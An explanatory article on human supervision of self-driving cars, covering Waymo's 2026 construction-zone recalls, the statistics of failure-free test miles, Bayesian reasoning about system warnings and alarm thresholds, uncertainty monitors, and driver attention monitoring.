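# Human monitoring of autonomous vehicles and other systems that cannot guarantee safety alone, and what the system should tell the person in an emergency

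## Why some automated systems still need a person watching

Human supervision of automation means having a person monitor a machine, stand by, or answer its requests in case it meets a situation it cannot handle. It matters most for systems that work well almost all the time but that nobody can show to be safe on their own. Self-driving cars are the main example, and their supervisors may sit in the driver's seat or in an office many miles away. Researchers and manufacturers disagree about what that person's job should be and what the system should tell them in an emergency.

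On May 18, 2026, seven driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove between the cones closing off a freeway lane in the San Francisco Bay Area and entered active roadworks. Six times in April, other Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo changed the software in June and also arranged for remote staff to give more help to any car that strayed into a freeway construction zone.

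Despite the fix, three Waymo cars later entered another closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Nobody was hurt, but California barred the company's cars from the state's freeways from November 11 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy in late November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Roadworks are common, but every crew lays out its cones a little differently, and the software could not handle some of those layouts.

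### Why nobody can guarantee safety in advance

Engineers of conventional safety-critical software start from a specification, a written statement of what the program must do, and check the program against it. To build the perception software in a self-driving car, developers instead give a neural network a great many labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its answers fit the labels. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, explains that data determine what a learned program does, whereas a classical program follows written instructions. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels amount to a closed lane, which is largely why developers use machine learning for the job. More diligence would therefore not supply the missing specification.

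Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give a formula for the error that matters:

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the correct answer, and O(x) is the probability of encountering x in use. The bracketed term equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, so G is the chance of a wrong answer on an input drawn at random from real operation. Developers do not fully know f or O. They know the correct answer only for examples people have labelled, and the frequency of each input depends on weather, local habits, new kinds of vehicle and the placement of roadworks.

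A longer list of situations helps less than one might hope, because conditions can combine in too many ways to list. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 because, on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. Another recall, in November, followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal reported that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and that something then temporarily obstructed the officer. A careful test planner would have listed "officer directing traffic" but would have been much less likely to list an officer who gives a direction and is then obstructed. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations, and a road has far more than twenty conditions.

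All of these failures could happen without a broken part. Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when everything works as built but the design or its specification is inadequate for road conditions.

### What failure-free miles can show

A developer who cannot list every situation the vehicle might face can still test it on the road and count failures, but learning anything about rare events this way takes a lot of driving.

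Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per mile, and what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is very nearly e^(−λn). After n clean miles, the developer can ask how high λ could be before such a record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

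After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand failure-free miles therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly three per thousand miles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 uses the same formula to determine when a road test may stop.

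The distances are much longer for deaths. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 1.10 people died on US roads per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. Its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, though first-quarter rates are usually low. At the 2025 rate, a developer's cars would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate) before it could claim with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than traffic in general.

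In a well-known 2016 study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the policy institute RAND calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, then 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* later cited the 275-million-mile figure for an audience of engineers.

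Even that distance is a minimum. It would show only that the vehicle is as safe as human drivers, and most people want more from a machine. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets a target of 0.71 failures per 100 million miles, half its assumed human rate, and calculates a test distance of 844 million miles after doubling the result as a safety margin. NHTSA's rate also counts deaths rather than crashes. Fatal crashes are rarer than deaths because some kill several people, so a test that counts crashes must run longer. A failure during the test adds still more miles. The developer cannot keep driving until the average recovers, because extending a test after a bad result raises the chance of passing an unsafe system. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains, a severe enough event means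 changing the system and starting a new test. A developer could plan to tolerate one death, but the 3 in the formula would then become 4.7 and the distance would rise to about 430 million miles.

The city totals that Waymo publishes add up to about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, almost exactly the rule-of-three distance. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) had judged the company's earlier mileage too small for any claim about fatal crashes. Over the 271 million miles, Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had in the same places, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes happened, regardless of fault. This is strong evidence that the cars hurt people less often than human drivers do, but the record is not failure-free for serious injuries, and mileage alone would not establish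 a bound on deaths.

The formula holds only if the failure rate is constant and each mile is independent of the others. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions. Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas, and the June recall alone changed the software on every car capable of driverless operation. Counting only the miles since the last major change makes n much smaller, while counting all of them requires an argument that miles driven by the old software are evidence about the new.

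A fair objection to the formula is that it treats a car as a black box about which nothing is known except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 thread on a system safety mailing list, a safety researcher says that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, and prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. That seems the more realistic question. Counting the earlier evidence may well reduce the miles required, but only as far as that evidence deserves trust. The researcher still uses the simple calculation to check claims of great safety based on very little data.

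Averages can also hide poor performance in rare situations, no matter how many miles they cover. Closed lanes make up a tiny share of all driving, so a fleet could mishandle most of them and still have an excellent overall injury rate.

### What proofs and automatic checks can promise

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. When engineers can state the property, a proof can give them a guarantee that test driving cannot. For example, they can prove that a braking controller will stop the car before it reaches an obstacle, given the obstacle's true distance, a certain grip on the road and working brakes. The proof holds only under those conditions, and the distance comes from the perception software, which has no specification to verify it against.

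Researchers have tried to verify the networks themselves, but they mostly prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular image cannot change the network's answer. Bensalem and colleagues find that these methods work only when the network has few neurons or when few parts of the input can change. Older verification techniques already struggled with programs of several thousand lines, and a modern network may have millions or billions of neurons. Better provers should ease the problem of size, but they would not supply the missing specification. A proof that the answer stays the same around one photograph of a traffic cone does not show that the answer is right, and it does not extend to the next photograph. Bensalem and colleagues therefore aim for statistical guarantees, which are bounds on the probability of error. Engineers would use the bounds for a component to derive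 bounds for the whole vehicle. Such bounds again depend on knowing which situations the vehicle will meet and how often.

Automatic runtime checks use a second program, usually a simpler one, to monitor the system while it operates and trigger a fallback such as braking when some condition occurs. This guarantee is conditional too, because the response follows within a known time only if the sensors register the condition and the fallback works. A check covers only the conditions that someone thought to include and the departures from normal that the sensors can measure. Detecting a problem also does not ensure the right response. In the case of the flooded lanes, the software could detect the water, but the car still did not stop. Making the checks more sensitive can create a new danger, because a car that brakes for every harmless oddity on a freeway is unsafe. Proofs and checks can reduce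 the number of situations that the system handles badly, but they cannot guarantee that none remain.

### Levels of automation and the person's job

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into Levels 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. According to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), the levels are based on how much of the driving task a system performs on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. Three of the levels are relevant to this section.

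| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, partial automation (often called driver assistance) | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects the car at once |
| Level 3, conditional automation | Drives, and asks the person to take over when it cannot continue | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| Level 4, high automation | Drives within set limits and reaches a safe state without a driver's help | Need not drive |

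The "set limits" are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A domain might be dry freeways in daylight, or the mapped streets of one city. Keeping the car within these limits depends on the same fallible perception as the driving. For example, a rule against driving in a closed lane works only if the software can tell that the lane is closed.

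Engineers call the "safe state" a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives, so stopping on a quiet shoulder and stopping in a live freeway lane can both qualify.

A supervisor is the person who monitors an automated system or answers its requests, either in the vehicle or remotely. Supervisors do three different jobs. One is to watch the system throughout and notice problems without being prompted, as a Level 2 driver must. This job also exists at Level 4 during testing. Paoletto reported that after California's ban, Waymo planned to keep testing its cars on freeways with a trained specialist on board.

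A Level 3 driver must take over when the car issues a takeover request. The driver may have been reading, and has to work out what is happening on the road and start driving before the car reaches a situation it cannot handle.

In remote assistance, a person in a control centre gives the vehicle information or advice while it continues to drive itself. Shi and colleagues give the examples of classifying an object, interpreting another road user's hand gesture and approving a manoeuvre the system has proposed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, so a delay in the connection does far more harm.

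In any of these jobs, the system may give supervisors a warning, a probability or a suggested answer before they examine the scene. This information is called the system-provided prior, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much it should influence a decision. An accurate prior can save seconds when time is short, but it can direct the supervisor's attention away from the danger if it is wrong.

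There are four competing views of the supervisor's job. Some hold that a person should watch all the time, because nobody else will catch a failure the system misses. Others would let the person look away and take over only when called, relying on the system to detect its limits early enough. A third group wants the vehicle to drive itself, reach a safe state without help when it must, and request advice from a remote person when it cannot resolve a situation. Sceptics, drawing on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, reply that people cannot be relied on to watch for failures that rarely happen, and that a system whose safety depends on their doing so is badly designed.

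## How a prior from the system changes the decision to intervene

The term "system-provided prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is the probability someone assigns to something before seeing new evidence. Human-factors papers mostly use the terms uncertainty display, reliability display or likelihood display instead.

A prior can be general information about a type of situation, such as a notice that the car often fails at roadworks. It can also be a probability that changes from second to second, such as a 20% chance that the car is about to need help. Or the system may suggest an answer or an action, as when a car proposes a path around some cones and asks a remote assistant to approve it. A suggestion implies a probability even if the screen shows no number. If one in fifty such suggestions has been wrong, the assistant should start from a 2% chance of error.

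A live probability is of little use unless the supervisor knows which event it refers to and over what period. The safety monitor in *EvoEye* (2026) predicts whether the car will collide within a fixed number of seconds. A display of the chance of a closed lane ahead would give a different number, because the car may handle the closure safely. In the examples below, a hazard is a situation that will end badly unless the person intervenes.

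### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule combines a prior with new evidence. The rule is simplest when written in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if there is a hazard than if there is none. The posterior is the probability of a hazard after the observation.

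Suppose 1 moment in 1,000 on a road is hazardous, and an alarm sounds in 99% of hazardous moments and 5% of safe ones. Over 100,000 moments, the alarm sounds in 99 of the 100 hazardous moments and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, are genuine. The alarm is quite informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 20, which means it multiplies the odds of a hazard by about 20. But those odds were only 1 to 999 before it sounded.

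The same rule applies to what supervisors see for themselves. Suppose a supervisor notices a gap in a line of cones, which is ten times as likely when there is a hazard as when there isn't. With a prior of 0.1%, seeing the gap raises the probability of a hazard to 1%. If the system has correctly warned that 20% of moments like this one are hazardous, seeing the gap raises it to 71%.

### When to intervene

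Whether 1% or 71% is enough to justify braking depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let C be the cost of a needless intervention and M the cost of a missed one, and treat a timely intervention as free and fully effective. If the probability of a hazard is p, intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and holding back has an expected cost of pM. The supervisor should act when pM is the larger, which means when

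p > C / (C + M)

If a missed hazard is 19 times as costly as a needless intervention, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Written in odds, the rule also gives the strength of evidence that the glance must supply:

likelihood ratio needed = (C / M) ÷ prior odds

With a prior of 0.1%, the evidence from a glance needs a likelihood ratio of about 53 to justify intervening, but with a prior of 20% the threshold falls to 0.21. A ratio below 1 is evidence against a hazard, so with the 20% prior the supervisor should intervene unless the view is clearly reassuring.

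The ratio of 19 keeps the arithmetic simple but is probably much too low for a freeway, where a missed hazard may kill someone and a needless intervention may delay the driver by a few seconds. If M were 999 times C, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and a driver should act on an alarm that is right 2% of the time. But C is not always small, since a sudden stop in fast traffic can itself cause a crash. Slowing down a little usually does less harm than stopping, so it makes sense at a lower probability of a hazard.

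Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and instruments pick out signals from noise, separates how well someone can see from how readily they act. It treats the evidence from a glance as a quantity that follows one bell curve in safe moments and another, overlapping curve in hazardous ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

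Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The criterion, β, is the likelihood ratio at which the person acts. A cleaner windscreen or better training raises d′, whereas a change in the prior should move only β. The values 53 and 0.21 are the best settings of β for the two priors.

With a β of 53, a supervisor with a d′ of 2 catches 16% of hazards and intervenes needlessly in about 0.14% of safe moments. With a β of 0.21, the same supervisor catches 96% of hazards but intervenes needlessly in 41% of safe moments. Either β is sensible if the prior used to set it is correct.

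### How a system estimates its own chance of failure

A neural network can give an answer a score of 0.99 without being right 99% of the time, so developers look for other signs that an answer may be wrong. In a common method called an ensemble, they train several networks on the same task and measure how much the answers differ. Dropout, a version that takes less computation, runs a single network several times and switches off a random selection of its units on each run.

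Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, ran a simulated driver five times in this way. Part of their measure is the spread in the network's estimates of how well the drive will go. The other part concerns the choice of action:

disagreement = H(average of the five distributions) − average of the five H values

H is entropy, which is higher the more evenly probability is spread over the possible actions. The disagreement is zero if every run gives braking and coasting a 50% chance each, because the runs produce identical probabilities, and it is large if some runs give braking a 100% chance while others give coasting a 100% chance. Only the second pattern suggests that the network has learned too little about the situation.

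Simulated vehicles failed more often when the measure showed higher uncertainty. About 1% of those in the least uncertain tenth collided, left the road or did not finish, compared with about 15% in the most uncertain tenth. However, the simulator gave the network the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so the experiment did not test whether the measure would detect a camera's mistakes.

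A ranking like this is usable as a prior only if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. The usual test groups predictions by stated probability, finds the gap between stated and actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. Marvi and colleagues report an average gap of 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. This is small compared with a failure rate of 15%, but larger than a rate of 1% and 14 times a base rate of 0.1%. Good calibration is also not enough, because a display that always showed the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but give the driver no new information. And since the test weights each group by its size, a system could badly understate the danger at roadworks, where cars spend little of their time, and still score well.

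In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) measured uncertainty in a planner that scores 8,192 possible paths. They sampled 100 candidate paths, grouped them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and calculated the entropy of the scores across the groups. Entropy is high when, for example, the planner favours left and right almost equally. They flagged a frame as a likely failure when the entropy passed half its maximum.

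The flags caught 62.8% of the frames on which the planner failed, with an overall accuracy of 73.6%. Because only 15.6% of frames were failures, never flagging anything would have been 84.4% accurate. These figures imply that about 24% of the other frames were also flagged, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. On this test set, a flag raised the probability of failure from 16% to 32%, and no flag lowered it to 8%. On a road where 1 moment in 1,000 is hazardous, the same flag would raise the probability from 0.1% to only about 0.26%.

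Sima and colleagues suggest that their measure could alert human drivers. They also tried an automatic response, replacing each flagged plan with the nearest of 20 cautious ones. The safety scores improved, but the score for progress along the route fell from 86.5 to 8.2, compared with 87.5 for human drivers. The car became safer largely because it hardly moved, which shows C clearly.

Another approach looks for unfamiliar inputs, using a program that learns what the network's internal activity looked like during training and raises a warning when that activity is unusual. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared this kind of monitor with a second model trained on examples of failure. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5.

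For a driving planner, the detectors of unfamiliar camera scenes were close to useless, scoring 0.50 and 0.53. A model trained to predict failures from the planner's internal activity scored 0.84, and one that used only the car's motion, route command and planned path scored 0.90. Detectors of unfamiliar scenes worked better for a network that maps lanes, where the best one scored 0.73. So the system will not necessarily fail in an unfamiliar scene, and training on actual failures seems to work better when a developer has enough of them.

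Advani and colleagues tried to predict several failures, including a planned path pointing more than 10 degrees away from the human driver's. The best monitors scored above 0.9 on this failure, but a monitor given only whether the car had an instruction to turn scored 0.8. Within sharp curves, every monitor was close to guessing. Much of the apparent skill therefore came from the fact that turns are harder than straight roads, which the supervisor could have learned from a standing notice. The scores were only about 0.7 for paths that came within a metre of another vehicle or a pedestrian, which matter more for safety.

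### Silent failure and false reassurance

The methods above are weakest against silent failures, in which the system is wrong but confident and so gives no warning. Networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same images and can share a blind spot, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A detector of unfamiliar inputs will not flag a dangerous scene that resembles a harmless one.

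*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives two examples from simulated driving in which an uncertainty monitor failed to prevent a collision. The monitor intervened only after three warnings in a row. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, the warning did not last that long, and the car hit the pedestrian. In another test, animals crossed the road and the monitor did not trigger at all, and the car collided again. The AutoAgent0 system, which checks the planned path separately, held the brake for the pedestrian even though the planner's scores showed no sustained uncertainty. Sima and colleagues report a similar case, in which their method for correcting uncertain plans left a bad plan in place because the planner's confidence in it was high.

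Such cases are not always rare. When Advani and colleagues set aside the fifth of frames that their best monitor rated riskiest, the failure rate fell from 31% across all frames to 17% in the rest. More than two-fifths of all failures were therefore in frames the monitor had rated safer. The study defined failure broadly, including any plan that strayed more than two metres on average from what the human driver did, but a supervisor who relaxed whenever the monitor gave no warning would still have missed many failures.

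In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish taking over when a system fails or reaches its limits from detecting its errors and deciding whether to override it. They suggest that communicating uncertainty may be a prerequisite for effective oversight. This helps with a handover, but it helps less with detecting errors, because the system has no uncertainty to communicate about some of the errors that most need a person to catch them.

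An alarm's silence is also evidence under Bayes' rule. Its likelihood ratio is the share of hazards the alarm misses divided by the share of safe moments in which it stays quiet. For the alarm that catches 99% of hazards and sounds in 5% of safe moments, this is 0.01 / 0.95, or about 0.01. A supervisor who approaches roadworks with a prior of 20% and hears nothing would put the chance of a hazard at about 0.3%. But if the developer measured the 99% on ordinary roads and the alarm catches only 40% of hazards at roadworks, silence should lower the probability only to about 14%.

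In the worked example, suppose hazards are present in 20% of moments at some roadworks, but the screen shows 0.1%. The supervisor sees the suspicious gap in the cones, estimates a 1% probability of a hazard, and doesn't intervene because the threshold is 5%. The true probability is 71%, so not intervening has an expected cost of 13.6C, compared with 0.3C for intervening.

A supervisor with a d′ of 2 who believes the screen will use a β of 53 when 0.21 would be right. In 1,000 such moments, containing 200 hazards, this person misses about 167 hazards instead of 8, and the total cost rises from about 470C to about 3,180C. The supervisor's eyesight and attention have not changed, and a person reviewing the video might well ask how a competent supervisor could have ignored what was in plain view.

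The opposite mistake, overstating the danger, does less harm per moment, but the harm is still substantial. If the screen shows 20% on an ordinary road where the true figure is 0.1%, the same supervisor intervenes needlessly about 410 times in 1,000 moments, and the expected loss rises from about 17C to about 410C. Because ordinary moments also vastly outnumber dangerous ones, a developer cannot fix false reassurance by making every warning more alarming.

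How much supervisors should trust such information depends on how good it is. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) models this by comparing how much a person shifts their criterion between alert and no alert with how much they should shift it. A person who trusts a poor aid too much may perform worse than with no aid, while one who trusts it too little only loses some of its small benefit. This favours caution with an aid whose record is short or comes from other kinds of road.

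### When person and system share a camera

Combining a warning with a glance by multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct only if the two sources err independently. The complete rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(system) × LR(glance, given the system's output)

The last term measures how much the glance adds once the system's answer is known. If the glance and the system's answer rest on the same data, using the glance's ordinary likelihood ratio there counts the same evidence twice.

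Suppose that low sun blinds a camera at roadworks where the prior probability of a hazard is 20%. The software reports a clear road in 25% of hazardous moments and 95% of safe ones, so a report of "clear" lowers the probability of a hazard to about 6%, just above the 5% threshold. A remote assistant then looks at the video and also sees a clear road. If the assistant has the same error rates as the software and their errors are independent, the probability falls to 1.7% and the car may proceed. But if the assistant is looking through the same glare and will always reach the same answer as the software, the probability stays at about 6% and the car should wait.

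*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a formula for the best sensitivity that a person and an automated detector can reach together:

d′max = √(d′human² + d′automation²)

If the person and the alarm each have a d′ of 2, the pair can reach about 2.8, assuming their errors are independent. If they always made the same errors, the pair would stay at 2. The ResQu paper adds that the pair will usually fall short of the maximum because a yes-or-no alarm doesn't show the person whether the evidence barely passed its threshold or far exceeded it.

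A driver looking through the windscreen has a separate view from the car's camera, though fog can obscure both. A remote assistant relies on what the vehicle sends, and a radiologist may read the same scan as the software, so either may count the system's evidence twice. The display alone can also cause double counting. If a car shows a 20% risk and sounds an alarm because the risk has reached 20%, the driver has received the same information twice. A driver also double counts by adding an allowance for roadworks to a live probability that already includes one.

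### Where to set an alarm

An alarm's designer must choose how much evidence should trigger it. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that even a sensitive collision-warning system could produce mostly false alarms because imminent collisions are rare. Parasuraman and Hancock worked through the calculation in a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1999).

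They considered a warning system with a d′ of 5, far higher than the supervisor's in the worked example. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it detects 99.2% of impending collisions. If a collision is impending in 1 of 1,000 cases, only one alarm in six is true, and at 1 in 10,000 only one in fifty is. Raising detection to 99.9% at the lower base rate would leave one true alarm in 286.

A more realistic base rate comes from an analysis of 35,689 pairs of vehicles recorded by road sensors on Interstate 40 in Albuquerque, which estimated 173 crashes per million times the car in front stopped. At that rate, even a warning with a 99.99% hit rate and a 0.01% false-alarm rate would be right only about two times in three. The estimate is rough because the drivers in the data were already braking to avoid collisions.

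A designer can make alarms more believable by requiring stronger evidence before they sound. For the warning with a d′ of 5 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, Parasuraman and Hancock calculate that β must be at least 181 for four-fifths of alarms to be true, compared with about 1.5 at the earlier setting. The stricter setting would miss about 7% of impending collisions, while the earlier one missed less than 1%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many of the earlier setting's extra detections a driver weary of false alarms would have acted on.

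The arithmetic counts every alarm without a hazard as false, but drivers may not see them all that way. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish random alarms, which the driver cannot interpret, from unnecessary alarms, which occur when the algorithm classifies a situation as hazardous but the driver does not. A driver can at least understand an unnecessary alarm, such as one triggered when a car ahead brakes and then turns off.

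Sometimes the better choice is to let the machine act without asking. Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) offers a way to decide, based on the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of failure. In the notation used here, with a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, the expected cost per moment is

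p · m · M + (1 − p) · f · C

and the job should go to whichever has the lower total. Applied to 100,000 moments of the worked example, with M = 19C and a supervisor with a d′ of 2, the formula gives these approximate results:

| Who decides | Missed hazards | Needless interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever intervenes | 100 | 0 | 1,900C |
| The car brakes at every alarm | 1 | 4,995 | 5,014C |
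| A person watches without an alarm | 84 | 143 | 1,733C |
| A person looks after each alarm and weighs both | 31 | 341 | 933C |

Automatic braking on this alarm would be worse than never braking, although the alarm catches 99% of hazards. The alarm and the person together cost about half as much as the person alone, if their errors are independent. But the ranking depends heavily on the costs. If M were 999C, braking at every alarm would cost about 6,000C and never intervening almost 100,000C. The third row is also based on a person who keeps looking carefully at all 100,000 moments, which the sceptics would say nobody does.

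### Graded alarms

A two-state alarm gives the same signal for a 6% risk and a 90% risk. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested a likelihood alarm, which has several levels showing how probable it is that the event is real. Participants did a tracking task while deciding whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. They found that likelihood alarms could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to the load on it. Only four people took part, so the experiment showed that the idea could work but not how much it would help.

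*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared two-, three- and four-state alarms in an experiment with 44 students. Each student ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The student could repair a container or let it pass, but could not inspect it. Thirty per cent of the containers were faulty. All three systems had a d′ of 1.7 and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. They differed only in how they divided those alerts.

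| System | Alert | Chance that it was true | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-state | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-state | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with the graded systems matched their responses to the reliability of each alert. They made fewer wrong decisions than those with the two-state alarm, and the four-state system did better than the three-state one. But the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers that students let through did not differ significantly between the systems, and in driving the equivalent error, failing to intervene when needed, matters most. The 34 yellow alerts in the four-state system would have included about six faulty containers, and students acted on just one of those alerts.

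The rule for intervening helps to explain this. Students lost two points for either kind of mistake, so C equalled M and the threshold was 50%. They had good reason to ignore yellow alerts, and would have scored better by ignoring even the two-state alarm, whose alerts meant a 43% chance of a fault. Their apparent loss of faith in the alarm was partly a sensible response to the payoffs. If missing a fault had lost them 19 times as many points as acting needlessly, they should have acted on every alert, and the alert level would not have changed the best decision. The experiment therefore supports graded alarms where needless action has serious consequences, but does not show whether they would reduce misses among people who had much more to lose from a miss.

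The extra level may not have been what helped, either. Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students in the four-state group mostly acted on red and amber and ignored yellow, much as if they had a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold. The same laboratory later compared such an alarm with the others, using results from 59 participants, and people missed the fewest faults with it. The alarm itself missed more faults by design, but people obeyed it almost every time. In an earlier experiment by the group, participants who could check the raw data behind each alert made equally few errors with graded and two-state alarms, although the graded alarm left them more time for their other task. Drivers can usually check an alarm by looking at the road, if they have time, so grading may help less in a car than in the simulated plant.

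## The view that a person should watch all the time

Carmakers that sell driver assistance tell the driver to watch the road for the whole trip, however well the car drives. Developers who test driverless prototypes with a trained safety driver on board also rely on that person to watch throughout. Lex Fridman, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early and unusually full defence of constant monitoring in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2018). He argued that driving is very difficult, that people are very good at it, and that engineers can get people and machines to do it well together.

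### The argument for constant watching

People and software fail in different ways. Software does not get sleepy or pick up a phone, and a person can usually tell what a police officer's wave means. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a crash requires both at the same moment. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, describe the overall failure rate as the rate at which the system fails multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor does not correct. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver corrects 99% of them. An uncorrected mistake then happens once every million miles. Without the driver, the car would have to make dangerous mistakes a hundredth as often to match that rate.

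Supervision also lets people use the technology years before it could work without them. Fridman argued that perception, mapping and planning must all be exceptional in a fully autonomous car, because nobody will take over in the last 1% of odd situations. With a driver watching, these parts need only be good, but the parts that sense and communicate with the driver must be exceptional. Supervised cars on the road also collect examples of rare situations, which developers can use for training. Tesla has boasted that its global fleet drives half a million miles, a lifetime's driving, every three and a half minutes.

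One objection to this view is that drivers stop watching. Supporters answer that the car can monitor the driver. An employer can do more by selecting and training safety drivers and limiting their shifts. Even so, a test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Safety in this example depends on the driver correcting 99% of the car's mistakes. Gerling Konrad and colleagues warn that supervisors find it harder to ensure safety as the system matures. If the car became ten times better but the driver corrected only 90% of its mistakes, the pair would be as safe as before. At 80%, they would be half as safe. Driver monitoring is meant to keep the share of mistakes the driver corrects from falling.

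### How a car monitors its driver

The older method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Hands resting on the wheel turn it slightly even on a straight road, and a sensor registers the force. If the sensor registers nothing for a set time, the car treats the hands as off the wheel. Torque doesn't show where the driver is looking, so a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. A weight hung on the rim can also register as a hand, and an attentive driver who holds the wheel too lightly can set off a false alarm. Some carmakers use touch sensors instead, which solve only the problem of false alarms.

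Gerling Konrad and colleagues tested a system in Sydney that films the driver with an infrared camera, which helps in uneven light and can pick out the eyes behind sunglasses. One neural network finds the head in the picture, and another marks points on the face. The software uses the outer corners of the eyes and the angles of the jaw to calculate which way the head is turned, and a filter removes implausible jumps.

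The software then compares the direction of the driver's head with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians that the car has detected. Objects in a 10-degree zone where the driver is facing count in full, and those in a 5-degree zone beyond it count half. An algorithm classifies each drive as regular or low attention based on the share of objects the driver appears to have looked at.

Seven people took turns as the supervisor over 25 laps, and the algorithm rated attention as low on 10 of those laps. The researchers also saw attention decline as people got used to the car. The trial was small, and the algorithm was set to sort the laps into two groups, so it would have produced two even if attention had varied little. Nobody tested whether the people in the low group would have reacted late to a hazard.

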